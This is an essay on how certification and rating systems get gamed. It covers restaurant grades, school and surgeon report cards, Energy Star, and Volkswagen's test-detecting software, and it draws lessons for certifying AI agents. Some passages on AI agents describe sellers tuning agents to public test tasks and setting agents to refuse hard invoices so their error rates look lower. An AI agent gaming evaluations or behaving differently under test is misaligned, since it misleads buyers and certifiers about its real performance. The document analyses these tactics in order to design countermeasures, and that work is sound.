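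Random assignment of testers comes next. It directly prevents certifier shopping and was part of the only package of reforms that has passed a randomised test. The testers could be assigned by a regulator, as in Gujarat, by a certifier that keeps a list of approved testers, or by a large customer. A voluntary scheme that did this might lose applicants to a rival that let sellers choose their own testers.

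The evidence for fee pooling also comes from Gujarat, but pooling probably does little by itself. If sellers still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will get more work even when their fees come from a common pool. Pooling is mainly useful alongside assigning auditors to sellers, because an auditor whose fee is already set can't negotiate a higher one in return for a favorable report.

The evidence for publishing failed certification attempts is weaker and mixed. The credit-rating case shows the harm that secrecy allowed, but in Farhi and colleagues' model, publication can drive sellers away from strict certifiers. Publishing the certifier's own record avoids that problem. Edelman suggested that regulators make trust authorities publish complaints about the sites they certify, as the American government publishes complaints about airlines. Buyers could then see which certifier's customers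 draw the most complaints.

Liability has the least evidence to support it. Edelman argued that trust authorities should face lawsuits over their worst mistakes, but noted that similar claims against rating agencies and auditors had produced mixed results. At the time, TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certificates. In the example with a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, damages would have to exceed $400,000 for each false pass to make cheating unprofitable for the large certifier. A small audit firm may not have that much money, so liability would work only if the firm also had to carry insurance.

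## What did restaurant hygiene grades change?

Restaurants can't choose their hygiene inspectors or negotiate the fee, so public hygiene grades avoid the main weakness of seller-pays certification. But inspectors still face some pressure, and researchers disagree about whether the grades have made anyone healthier.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county government voted to introduce letter grades, and from January 1998 inspectors issued a grade card at the end of each inspection. They started from 100 points and deducted a set number for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature or 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The card showed the numerical score if it was below 70.

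Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card. Some required it immediately, while others took months. By the end of 1998, 80% of restaurants were in cities that required it. Elsewhere, restaurants received the same card but could choose not to show it, much as restaurants in Maricopa County could later decline a grade.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences in timing to estimate the cards' effects. They combined the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' quarterly revenue from sales tax records and California hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Cities with cleaner or richer restaurants did not adopt the rule noticeably earlier or later than others, which suggests that the delays were bureaucratic.

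The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, but much of the increase came from changes in scoring. In July 1997, the county stopped counting the inspector's overall impression of a restaurant, which raised scores by about 8 points. After adjusting for this and a smaller change in March 1998, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory posting raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary posting by 3.25. These estimates depend mainly on comparing scores before and after January 1998, because every restaurant inspected after that date got a grade card.

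The revenue evidence is stronger. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants got their first card months before others. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare the two groups. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% at B restaurants and fell by 1% at C restaurants.

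Where posting was voluntary, A restaurants gained only 3.3%, and B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse than A restaurants. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had led customers to think posting was compulsory everywhere. Customers would have assumed a restaurant with no card was still waiting for its inspection. Restaurants with poor grades could therefore hide among those that had none, as in Dye's argument about sellers with no test results.

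### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors?

After grade cards were introduced, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Some may have done just enough to earn an A, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Inspectors had reason to be lenient, because an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and missing it by one point could cost an average restaurant about $13,000 a year.

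Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to test whether kitchens had really become cleaner. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose 3.2% in the rest of California. Using other digestive disorders as a further comparison, they estimated that compulsory posting had cut food-related admissions by 20%, and voluntary posting by 13%.

Hospital admissions could have fallen because customers moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones, even if no kitchen improved. To test this, Jin and Leslie divided the restaurants in each area into three groups by hygiene score and tracked customer spending in each group. Spending shifted too little to explain the whole fall in illness. They estimated that meals had become safer by about the same amount in restaurants and at home, and attributed the improvement at home to supermarkets, which also received grade cards.

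The one piece of evidence that did not depend on hospital records was a 19% fall in violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. An inspector can't easily ignore such a fault, because the next inspector will see it too, and a restaurant can't fix it just for the day of the visit.

### A salmonella outbreak

The 20% figure became influential. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the debates they examined. They had planned to build on the finding in their own trial, but noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied too much from year to year to show even a 20% effect reliably. They then collected hospital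 data for 1983 to 2009, reports of food-borne illness for 1990 to 2015 and salmonella cases back to 1964.

The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. The outbreak did not reach Northern California, which made it a poor comparison for Los Angeles. Neighbouring Orange County had the outbreak but no restaurant grades, and its salmonella cases fell as sharply as those in Los Angeles.

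| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, but the estimated effect was about as large as in Los Angeles.

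They also found a flaw in the method. Jin and Leslie had assumed that food poisoning and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food poisoning was falling while the other disorders were rising. Between 1995–97 and 1998–99, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. When the analysis allowed for separate trends and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory posting was zero.

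The outbreak may also explain why Jin and Leslie found that meals at home had become safer by about as much as restaurant meals. Safer eggs would produce that pattern even without grade cards.

In a 2019 reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie maintained that food-related hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

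Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, call this unlikely. Inspectors needed months to visit the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared gradually and in Los Angeles first. Instead, using the same method, they found an equally large effect from the first quarter of 1998 across Southern California, a region of more than 55,000 square miles. Admissions had also been falling since 1994.

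Their explanation fits the evidence better, but the zero estimate doesn't prove that grades had no effect, because the data are so erratic that the margin of error includes a fall in admissions of up to about 18%. The trial that Ho and colleagues had been planning gives a better test. Seattle and King County introduced grades in a randomised order, and the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in reported illnesses. It found no evidence of a health benefit.

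Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and said they had no evidence against them. Customers therefore probably responded to the cards. The fall in building faults suggests that some restaurants made repairs, but it is much less clear that fewer people fell ill.

### Almost everyone gets an A

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found that of 8,941 graded restaurants there, eight had a B and none had a C. Among restaurants with scores, 703 had exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and two had 89.

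In San Diego, 99.9% of restaurants received the same grade, so customers could learn almost nothing from it. The scores behind the grades were more useful because they were reasonably consistent from one inspection to the next, but the grade left out most of that information.

A city can also make an A easier to get by lowering the threshold. Louisville required 93 points for an A until the end of 2010, then 90, and then 85 from September 2011. A restaurant could go from missing an A to earning one in less than a year without improving its score.

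Makofske notes in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that Los Angeles restaurant scores had long clustered suspiciously at the 90-point cut-off when the county introduced a new rule in 2017 for restaurants with several 4-point violations. Makofske argues that the letter grades may be part of the problem, because restaurants can persuade inspectors to record fewer violations. The same clustering above a cut-off appears in product labels.

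A bad grade can still change behaviour. *Disclosure Policies in Inspection Programs* examines a rule that gave some restaurants a lower grade than others with the same score. At later inspections, those with the lower grade received 17% to 27% fewer penalty points than the others. Sympathetic inspectors could account for some of the difference, but the comparison separates the grade's effect from the inspection's.

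### New York's inconsistent scores

New York City introduced letter grades in July 2010. Ho found that a New York restaurant's score in one year predicted little about how clean it would be later, even though New York's grades varied much more than San Diego's and so looked more informative. He also found no discernible reduction in food-borne illness.

Ho's explanation is that New York's rules were too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. San Diego inspectors started at 100 points and deducted up to 4 for each violation. New York inspectors added between 2 and 28 points for each violation, and a restaurant could in theory collect 1,286. An A required 13 points or fewer and 28 or more meant a C, so a single disputed violation could move a restaurant from an A to a C.

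A New York restaurant that missed an A got a free second inspection at least a week later, which could change its grade. When scores are inconsistent, a second inspection also raises the chance of getting an A by luck. A restaurant with a 40% chance of an A at each visit would have a 64% chance of getting at least one in two visits.

Restaurants could also dispute results at a hearing, which Silver, Rothbart and Bae's *By the Letter of Law?* describes as easily accessible. Hearings protect restaurants from unfair inspectors, but they also let restaurants contest bad grades, while nobody contests good ones.

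Ho found that settling grades took inspectors away from the restaurants that posed the greatest health risk, even though the city had allocated $3.2 million to introduce the system, raising its food safety budget by about 19%. A grading system can therefore reduce safety if it takes up time that inspectors would otherwise spend on the most dangerous kitchens.

### Hygiene scores on Yelp

Customers who see a card in the window have already travelled to the restaurant. Dai and Luca worked with the city of San Francisco and the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores while people were still deciding where to eat. Their paper *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones.

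They then added a warning that appeared only for restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, even though the score was already on the page. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests the warning led some to improve.

The study measured intentions, not sales or illness. But the restaurants could not choose whether to appear, and customers did not have to look up the results. The warning also avoided San Diego's problem of giving nearly every restaurant the same good grade, because it singled out a few bad ones.

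### What carries over to AI agents

A certificate can't be more informative than the inspections behind it. In the earlier lemons example, half of agents are worth $100 and the rest $20. If testing is free and always right, an agent that passes sells for $100. If testers judge only 75% of agents correctly, an agent that passes is worth $80 on average. At 60%, the average falls to $68, which is less than the $70 a good agent costs to supply, so good sellers leave the market despite the certificates.

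Certifiers can measure this problem by having two testers separately assess the same version of an agent and publishing how often they agree. Testers have little room to disagree when they count failures on a fixed set of tasks, but much more when they judge whether a company's data policy is adequate. A long standard full of such judgments could produce results as inconsistent as New York's restaurant grades.

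Outsiders found the clustering in San Diego because the county published every score. Nobody outside a certifier can make that check if it publishes only passes. The certifier could protect sellers' privacy by publishing the distribution of scores without names, which would still show any large group just above the pass mark.

The Los Angeles results also favour compulsory posting, because grades helped customers tell good restaurants from bad ones only where restaurants had to show them. An online marketplace for AI agents could imitate Yelp and show beside every product whether it has a certificate. But Los Angeles inspected every restaurant, so customers could compare all of them. Nobody tests every AI agent, so a "not certified" label would penalise small sellers who couldn't afford a test as well as sellers whose agents had failed one.

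Restaurants in Los Angeles had about two inspections a year, which makes more sense for a kitchen than for an AI agent. A kitchen's ventilation and walls stay much the same between visits, although staff and habits change. An agent can change overnight for every customer. If a seller updates its agent every month and a certifier tests it twice a year, the latest result describes the current version for only about two months of the year. This supports Mittal's proposal that a test result should expire as soon as the model behind an agent changes.

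Los Angeles let restaurant owners pay $161 for one extra inspection a year, so they could quickly replace a low grade after fixing a problem. Sellers of AI agents would also ask for a new test after improving an agent. They would have no reason to ask for one after an update that made the agent worse, so the certifier needs the right to order that test itself.

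## What happened when schools and surgeons were rated?

Ratings of schools and surgeons are harder to interpret than restaurant hygiene grades, which don't depend on who the customers are. Exam results depend partly on which pupils enrol, and death rates depend partly on how ill the patients were. Buyers can therefore mistake easy cases for good work, and providers can improve their ratings by changing whom they serve. Ratings of AI agents have the same problem, because an agent's success rate depends on the tasks its customers give it.

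### What a letter grade did to house prices

In 1999 Florida began giving its public schools grades from A to F. Where a family lives largely decides which school its children attend, so house prices give some idea of how much parents value a better grade. In *What's in a Grade?*, Figlio and Lucas (2004) followed repeated sales of the same homes and found that the grades affected prices beyond the effect of the test scores and other measures used to calculate them.

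A January 2001 draft of the paper gives figures for Gainesville. Figlio and Lucas compared sale prices within small neighbourhoods, averaging 143 houses each, in the months before and after the state announced the grades. Houses sold for over $9,000 more if the local school got an A rather than a B, holding other measures of school quality constant.

The distinction behind that $9,000 was slight. Finley, an elementary school, missed an A only because the share of its pupils passing the writing test had fallen by six percentage points in a year, just over the limit. Figlio and Lucas point out that an equally reasonable formula would have ranked some B schools above some A schools.

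Ries and Somerville (2010), in *School Quality and Residential Property Values*, report that the effect on prices shrank over the three years Figlio and Lucas studied and was generally insignificant over the whole period, except near schools that earned an A every year. More than half of the schools rated A, B or C received at least two different grades in those years, so buyers had reason to doubt any single grade. Ries and Somerville also cite Kane and Staiger's finding that about 70% of year-to-year changes in North Carolina elementary schools' scores did not persist. At that rate, a school whose scores rose by 10 points would, on average, keep about 3 of them.

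Similar effects have faded elsewhere. *Does the Housing Market React to New Information on School Quality?* found that house prices in Oslo responded substantially when school results first became public, then returned to their earlier levels after two to three months. Crespin (2025), in *The Value of School Social Climate Information*, lists five published studies that found an effect on house prices and tracked it over time. The effect faded within a year in four of them and lasted across years only for changes in English school inspection ratings.

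Crespin's study looked at ratings of Chicago schools on measures such as safety and family involvement. In the first three months after the ratings were published, home prices near the top-rated schools rose about 23% relative to those near the bottom-rated schools, but the gain averaged only about 7% over the school year. A price rise in the months after a certificate's launch is therefore weak evidence that buyers will keep paying for it.

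### Parents who got the scores in plain form

Low-income parents seem to give less weight to academic results when they choose a school, perhaps because they care less about them or because they find them hard to look up. Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, tested the second explanation in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a North Carolina school district where parents could apply to schools outside their neighbourhood. They used a 2004 change under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law on school performance, and a field experiment they ran during the district's 2006 round of school choice.

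In both cases, parents who received clear information about schools' test scores were significantly more likely to choose a higher-performing school, and their children did better in tests if they attended one. Some of parents' apparent indifference to academic quality therefore came from a lack of usable information. But the information mattered most to parents with a high-scoring school nearby, and families without one had little to gain from it.

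Ratings that people have to look up may help those who need them least. *Who Captures the Value from Organizational Ratings?* used the gradual rollout of GreatSchools' online school ratings between 2006 and 2015 to study their effect on American communities. House values, incomes and education levels diverged faster where the ratings were available, because affluent and educated families were better able to act on them. Small buyers of AI agents could fall behind large ones in the same way.

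### Report cards in Pakistani villages

The Florida and North Carolina studies mostly show how families respond to ratings. In *Report Cards*, Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017) also studied how schools respond, in Pakistani villages where parents could choose among several public and private schools. They gave report cards with school and child test scores to a random half of the villages and compared those villages with the rest.

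Test scores in the villages with report cards rose by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Private schools' fees fell by 17%, and primary enrolment rose by 4.5%.

Hidden quality can keep prices high, which may explain why fees fell here. In the lemons example, by contrast, a certificate let good sellers charge more. A parent who can't tell whether a cheaper school nearby is as good has a reason not to switch, so the current school can charge more. Once parents can compare scores, a school has to justify its fee. Enrolment also rose, which makes it unlikely that schools as a whole improved their results by turning weaker pupils away.

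This is the strongest evidence here that information alone can improve a market, because villages were randomly chosen to receive it. The setting was unusually favourable, with several schools close together and fees that could fall. A World Bank blog post on the study describes the results of school report cards worldwide as mixed.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools can also raise a rating without teaching better overall. Under No Child Left Behind, schools had to report how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. Extra teaching raised that number only if it moved a pupil past the cutoff, so schools had reason to concentrate on pupils just below it.

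Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago, which introduced a similar system in 1996 and then the federal one in 2002. Both reforms brought noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the least academically advantaged. In a press report quoted in slides from a talk on the paper, a teacher said, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teacher said they also had to cross off pupils who were already certain to pass, and concentrate on the rest.

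The average score and the pass rate can both rise under such a policy while weaker pupils gain nothing. Only separate results for those pupils would show this.

Some teachers went further and changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) developed a statistical method for detecting cheating from unusual jumps in a class's scores and suspicious patterns in its answers. Using it on tests taken by Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades, they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and Jacob and Levitt blame fixed thresholds in particular.

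The stakes could be much larger elsewhere. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, some California teachers could earn up to $25,000 extra if their school's scores rose enough, and some other states required all staff at failing schools to reapply for their jobs.

In spring 2002, Chicago's school system then used the method to choose more than 100 classrooms to retest under close supervision (Jacob and Levitt, *Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Scores dropped sharply in the classes the method had flagged for likely cheating. As with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, a second test exposed false results.

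### Surgeons and the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals with the hardest cases would not automatically look worst.

Deaths among New York's bypass patients then fell, and several studies credited the report cards with a dramatic improvement in care. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons had also started choosing healthier patients. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

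It was hard to tell better surgery from easier patients. Dranove and colleagues used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, covering nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients. Surgeons can turn down bypass patients because the operation is usually planned, but hospitals have little choice about which heart attack patients arrive. If surgeons were selecting patients, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier compared with those elsewhere, while heart attack patients should not.

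The severity of illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such decline.

Dranove and colleagues then followed the heart attack patients for a year, whether or not they had surgery. Their chance of a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the extra operations all went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients became less likely to have an angioplasty, an alternative in which a doctor widens the blocked artery from inside. Treatment also started later for many patients.

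Healthier patients gained little from the extra surgery. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier ones, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, on a base of 5.5%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run. When they looked only at people who had a bypass, as the earlier studies had, deaths within a year seemed to fall by about one percentage point.

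Adjusting for illness did not prevent selection, because doctors know more about their patients than any database contains. Suppose the database shows only whether a patient has diabetes, and the predicted death rate for diabetic patients is 6%. The surgeon can see that half have a mild form, with a 3% risk, and half a severe form, with a 9% risk. A surgeon who accepts only the mild cases will have half the predicted deaths and look twice as good as average without operating any better.

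Dranove and colleagues suggest two more reasons surgeons might avoid sick patients. A poor surgeon may do nearly as well as a good one on healthy patients, so treating only those patients hides the difference in skill. When a rating covers few operations, one or two unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, which makes risky patients unattractive even if the risk adjustment is right on average.

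The report cards did some good. More of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues warn against reading their results too negatively, since the data cover at most the first four years, too little time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve their skills.

The evidence that providers selected patients is stronger than the evidence that the cards did net harm. Only two states published such cards, so anything else that changed in their heart care at the time could have affected the results. The main findings held after a check for earlier trends and in a comparison with only the neighbouring states, although the rise in hospital spending was then no longer significant. A later study by Chen and Meinecke, as described in Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients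 to improve scores* (2012), also found that providers select patients when ratings are public, but it found improvements in quality too, which complicates any claim that the harm outweighs the benefit.

### How sellers of agents could choose easy cases

Providers put more effort into whatever a rating measures, and those who control their intake can raise their rating by taking easier cases. Sellers of AI agents often have this control, and the simplest way to use it is to certify only the safest use. A seller whose agent drafts letters and pays invoices might submit only the drafting for testing, then display the badge on its home page. A certifier could discourage this by listing on the certificate any uses the seller advertises but did not submit for testing.

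If the test tasks are public, a seller can also train or adjust the agent to do well on them, much as Chicago schools concentrated on the pupils who could change the pass rate. The score may then rise with little improvement on other work. In that case, a retest with fresh tasks would show a drop, as the Chicago retests did.

The closest parallel to the surgeons is an agent that refuses hard tasks. Suppose a customer sends an agent 1,000 invoices. It makes a mistake on 0.5% of the 900 routine ones and on 10% of the 100 unusual ones, such as those with a new bank account or a missing order number. It gets about 14.5 wrong, or 1.45%. If the seller sets it to refuse 80 of the unusual invoices, it gets about 6.5 wrong out of 920, which cuts its error rate by about half, to 0.7%, though it is no better at paying invoices.

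The refusals may still be good for the customer, since an agent that passes doubtful payments to a person is safer than one that guesses, just as some very ill patients are better off without surgery. But someone has to deal with 80 invoices by hand, and a buyer comparing error rates would not see this work. A certificate should therefore report how many tasks the agent refused as well as how many it got wrong.

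Easy tasks also hide differences between agents, just as healthy patients hide differences between surgeons. Suppose a good agent gets 0.5% of routine invoices wrong and a poor one 1%. In a test of 200 routine invoices, they would make about one and two mistakes respectively, a difference that could easily be luck. If they get 10% and 40% of unusual invoices wrong, they would make about 20 and 80 mistakes on 200 of those. A certifier therefore needs plenty of hard tasks to tell agents apart, even if customers rarely send them.

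### Adjusting for difficulty

When ratings come from real work, a fair comparison has to account for the mix of tasks. Suppose two agents handle refund requests, but agent A works mainly for shops with simple requests, while half of agent B's requests involve a dispute.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on simple requests | 95% | 97% |
| Success on disputed requests | 80% | 85% |
| Share of requests that are disputed | 10% | 50% |
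| Overall success rate | 93.5% | 91% |
| Success rate if 30% were disputed | 90.5% | 93.4% |

Agent B is better at both kinds of request but has the lower overall success rate. Weighting both agents' success rates by the same mix of requests ranks them correctly. To do that, the certifier needs to know how many requests of each kind each agent handled and how many succeeded.

That information is usually in the seller's or the customer's records, and much of it is confidential. The seller may also decide which requests count as disputed, and it can raise its success rate on disputes by labeling some simple requests as disputed. The certifier would need to sample the records and sort the requests itself. Even then, the seller may know which disputes are easy to settle, as surgeons knew which diabetic patients were mild cases.

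Another approach is to rate providers on everyone who needs help. Dranove and colleagues suggest report cards covering all patients with an illness, such as a heart attack, rather than only those who had a particular operation. A hospital can't improve its rating by refusing surgery, because the patient still counts. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and they found no robust evidence that treatment there shifted away from sicker patients. But those states used less detailed records, and the ratings may have had little influence.

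The equivalent for an AI agent is to count every request a customer sends, including those the agent refuses or passes to a person. The invoice agent would then have completed about 91% of the 1,000 invoices correctly, passed 8% to a person and made mistakes on less than 1%. A seller could still improve these figures by choosing customers with simple work, so the certifier would have to adjust for that too.

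Buyers may not use an adjusted rating even when it is fairer than a raw one. In August 2010 the Los Angeles Times rated 470 elementary schools and about 6,000 teachers by their "value-added", an estimate of how much they had raised pupils' scores after allowing for earlier results and background. This is a fairer measure of teaching than average scores, which largely reflect who enrols. *Does the Market Value Value-Added?* (Imberman and Lovenheim, 2013) found that the ratings had no detectable effect on house prices.

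Lack of publicity doesn't explain that. The newspaper's database had more than 230,000 page views by late afternoon on the first day, and 37 articles or editorials on the subject had appeared by May 2011. A school one standard deviation better on value-added would have raised nearby house prices by 0.7% at most, while earlier studies had found a price difference of 2% to 5% for average test scores.

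Imberman and Lovenheim suggest that home buyers may not care much about a school's ability to raise scores, or may have ignored a complicated statistic that experts disputed. If complexity was the reason, a certifier could adjust for difficulty in its own calculations and publish the result in plain terms, such as how many of 100 typical refund requests each agent would settle correctly.

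## What do product labels and marketplace badges show?

Some product labels have gone to products that fell short of the standard, and a few to products that didn't exist. Yet product labels should be among the easiest certificates to get right, because the result of testing a toaster, unlike a surgeon's rating, doesn't depend on who the customers are.

### Who insists on a safety mark

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of the bureau that American fire insurers set up in 1894. A manufacturer that wants the UL mark on a lamp sends in samples, and UL's engineers test them against a published safety standard, for instance by checking whether the lamp overheats. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may put the mark on lamps of that design. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced, usually several times a year, to check that it still makes the lamp the same way. The manufacturer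 pays for both the testing and the inspections.

Rival laboratories offer similar marks, so a manufacturer could look for the most lenient laboratory. But the laboratories generally test against the same published standards, and the federal agency for workplace safety decides which laboratories' marks count for electrical equipment used at work. A laboratory that lost the agency's recognition would lose much of its business.

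No general federal law in the United States requires a household lamp to carry a testing laboratory's mark. Demand for the mark comes mainly from organisations that would pay for a fire or can block a sale. Insurers were the first to want the tests, because they paid the claims. Most states and cities have adopted an electrical code that calls for approved equipment, and local inspectors usually accept a recognised laboratory's mark as proof. Many large retailers refuse to stock electrical goods without one.

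A retailer that refuses to sell lamps without the UL mark solves a problem that individual shoppers can't. If buyers give unmarked products the benefit of the doubt, sellers with something to hide can leave the mark off. The retailer's refusal prevents this in its stores, which protects even customers who have never heard of UL.

A certification mark covers only what the laboratory tested. When hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, a charger could carry a UL mark, but UL had no standard for the complete hoverboard. It published one early in 2016. The Consumer Product Safety Commission then told manufacturers and sellers to meet it, and that July companies recalled about half a million hoverboards. Similarly, testing an AI model without the agent's tools doesn't test the complete agent.

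### Refrigerators that just qualify

Energy Star shows how manufacturers respond to a pass mark. To earn the label, a refrigerator has to use a set percentage less electricity than the federal limit for its size and type. The margin was 10% until 2004, 15% until April 2008 and then 20% until 2014.

In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003. Most models only just met either the legal limit on energy use or the Energy Star requirement, and few used less energy than Energy Star allowed. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened the requirement, usually with a year's notice, manufacturers introduced models at the new level that same year and dropped those that no longer qualified.

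Manufacturers could match the requirement this closely because they had only one to meet. Dishwashers and clothes washers have to meet a combined requirement for energy and water, and their scores clustered less closely around it. Houde suspects that a combined requirement is harder to design for.

A fixed requirement therefore gives sellers little reason to keep improving their products, but regular increases can give them one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), officials typically review a requirement once half the products sold in a category meet it, or about 35% for long-lived appliances. But the EPA has not worked on updates since early 2025, when its plans to eliminate the programme became public. The Department of Energy is due to take over the programme by July 2027. If manufacturers still behave as they did in Houde's data, few will exceed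 the current requirements in the meantime.

The label also raised prices, but by less than the difference in average list price between refrigerators that met the 2008 requirement ($1,719) and models that had never qualified ($1,540). The qualifying refrigerators were larger on average, and 25% of them had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9% of the others. To separate the label's effect from these features, Houde looked for cases where the label changed but the refrigerator did not.

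In January 2010, 21 refrigerator models lost the Energy Star label after a competitor reported that their manufacturers had understated their electricity use. Houde had price data for 16 of them. Their list prices fell by about 6% relative to models that kept the label, and stayed lower. The prices customers paid fell by between 1% and 4%, and recovered after about 12 weeks. Part of the fall may reflect the corrected electricity figures, which appeared on the compulsory EnergyGuide label at the same time.

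Houde also found 50 pairs of models that looked identical to a customer but used different amounts of electricity. After allowing for that difference, the markup on models with the label was about 1 to 2.6 percentage points higher. Across all the comparisons, Houde estimates the label's price premium at 1% to 6%.

Some buyers were willing to pay far more for the label than they would save on electricity. They used the label and ignored the EnergyGuide figures, while a more sophisticated group relied on the figures instead and many others ignored both. An earlier study, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018), concluded that the simple label may help some people notice energy use but lead others to skip the exact figures. If a short grade is published alongside a full report, some buyers who would have read the report will therefore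 stop at the grade.

### Fifteen products that didn't exist

For most of Energy Star's history, a manufacturer could get the label by sending the government a list of products that it said met the requirement. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this system. GAO staff invented four companies, with websites, mobile phones and rented mailboxes, and sought the label for 20 imaginary products.

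Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because its efficiency figures looked plausible.

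Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an outside body. Officials rejected two of these, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, because the required laboratory or trade body had not approved them. They approved the air cleaner because they accepted an emailed assurance from the fake company instead of asking UL whether the product met UL's ozone limit. Of the other 16 products, officials approved 14 and rejected none.

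Since 2011, an outside certifier has had to approve every product before it carries the label, using tests from a laboratory that the EPA recognises. Certifiers also retest some labelled models each year at the manufacturers' expense. They choose at least half of these at random. The rest can include models that have failed before, models that sell well and models that a competitor has asked them to check. According to EPA's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*, certifiers must report a failure within two business days.

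EPA (2024) reported that certifiers retested 1,218 models in 2023 and that the agency disqualified 74, or about 6%. The 6% isn't the failure rate for all labelled products, because certifiers chose some models on suspicion and some of the 74 may have failed tests in an earlier year. It also can't show how much the 2011 reform helped, because the 2010 investigation tested whether false claims could get through and didn't count how many real products fell short. But the EPA now publishes a list of disqualified models and checks whether shops still advertise them with the label, which makes a false claim riskier than before.

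### Cars that could recognise the test

Outside testing can also fail if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years this way.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen said about 11 million worldwide did.

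The official test was repeatable, which is normally a strength but also made it easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it.

Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and found their emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, in addition to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion that included buying back cars.

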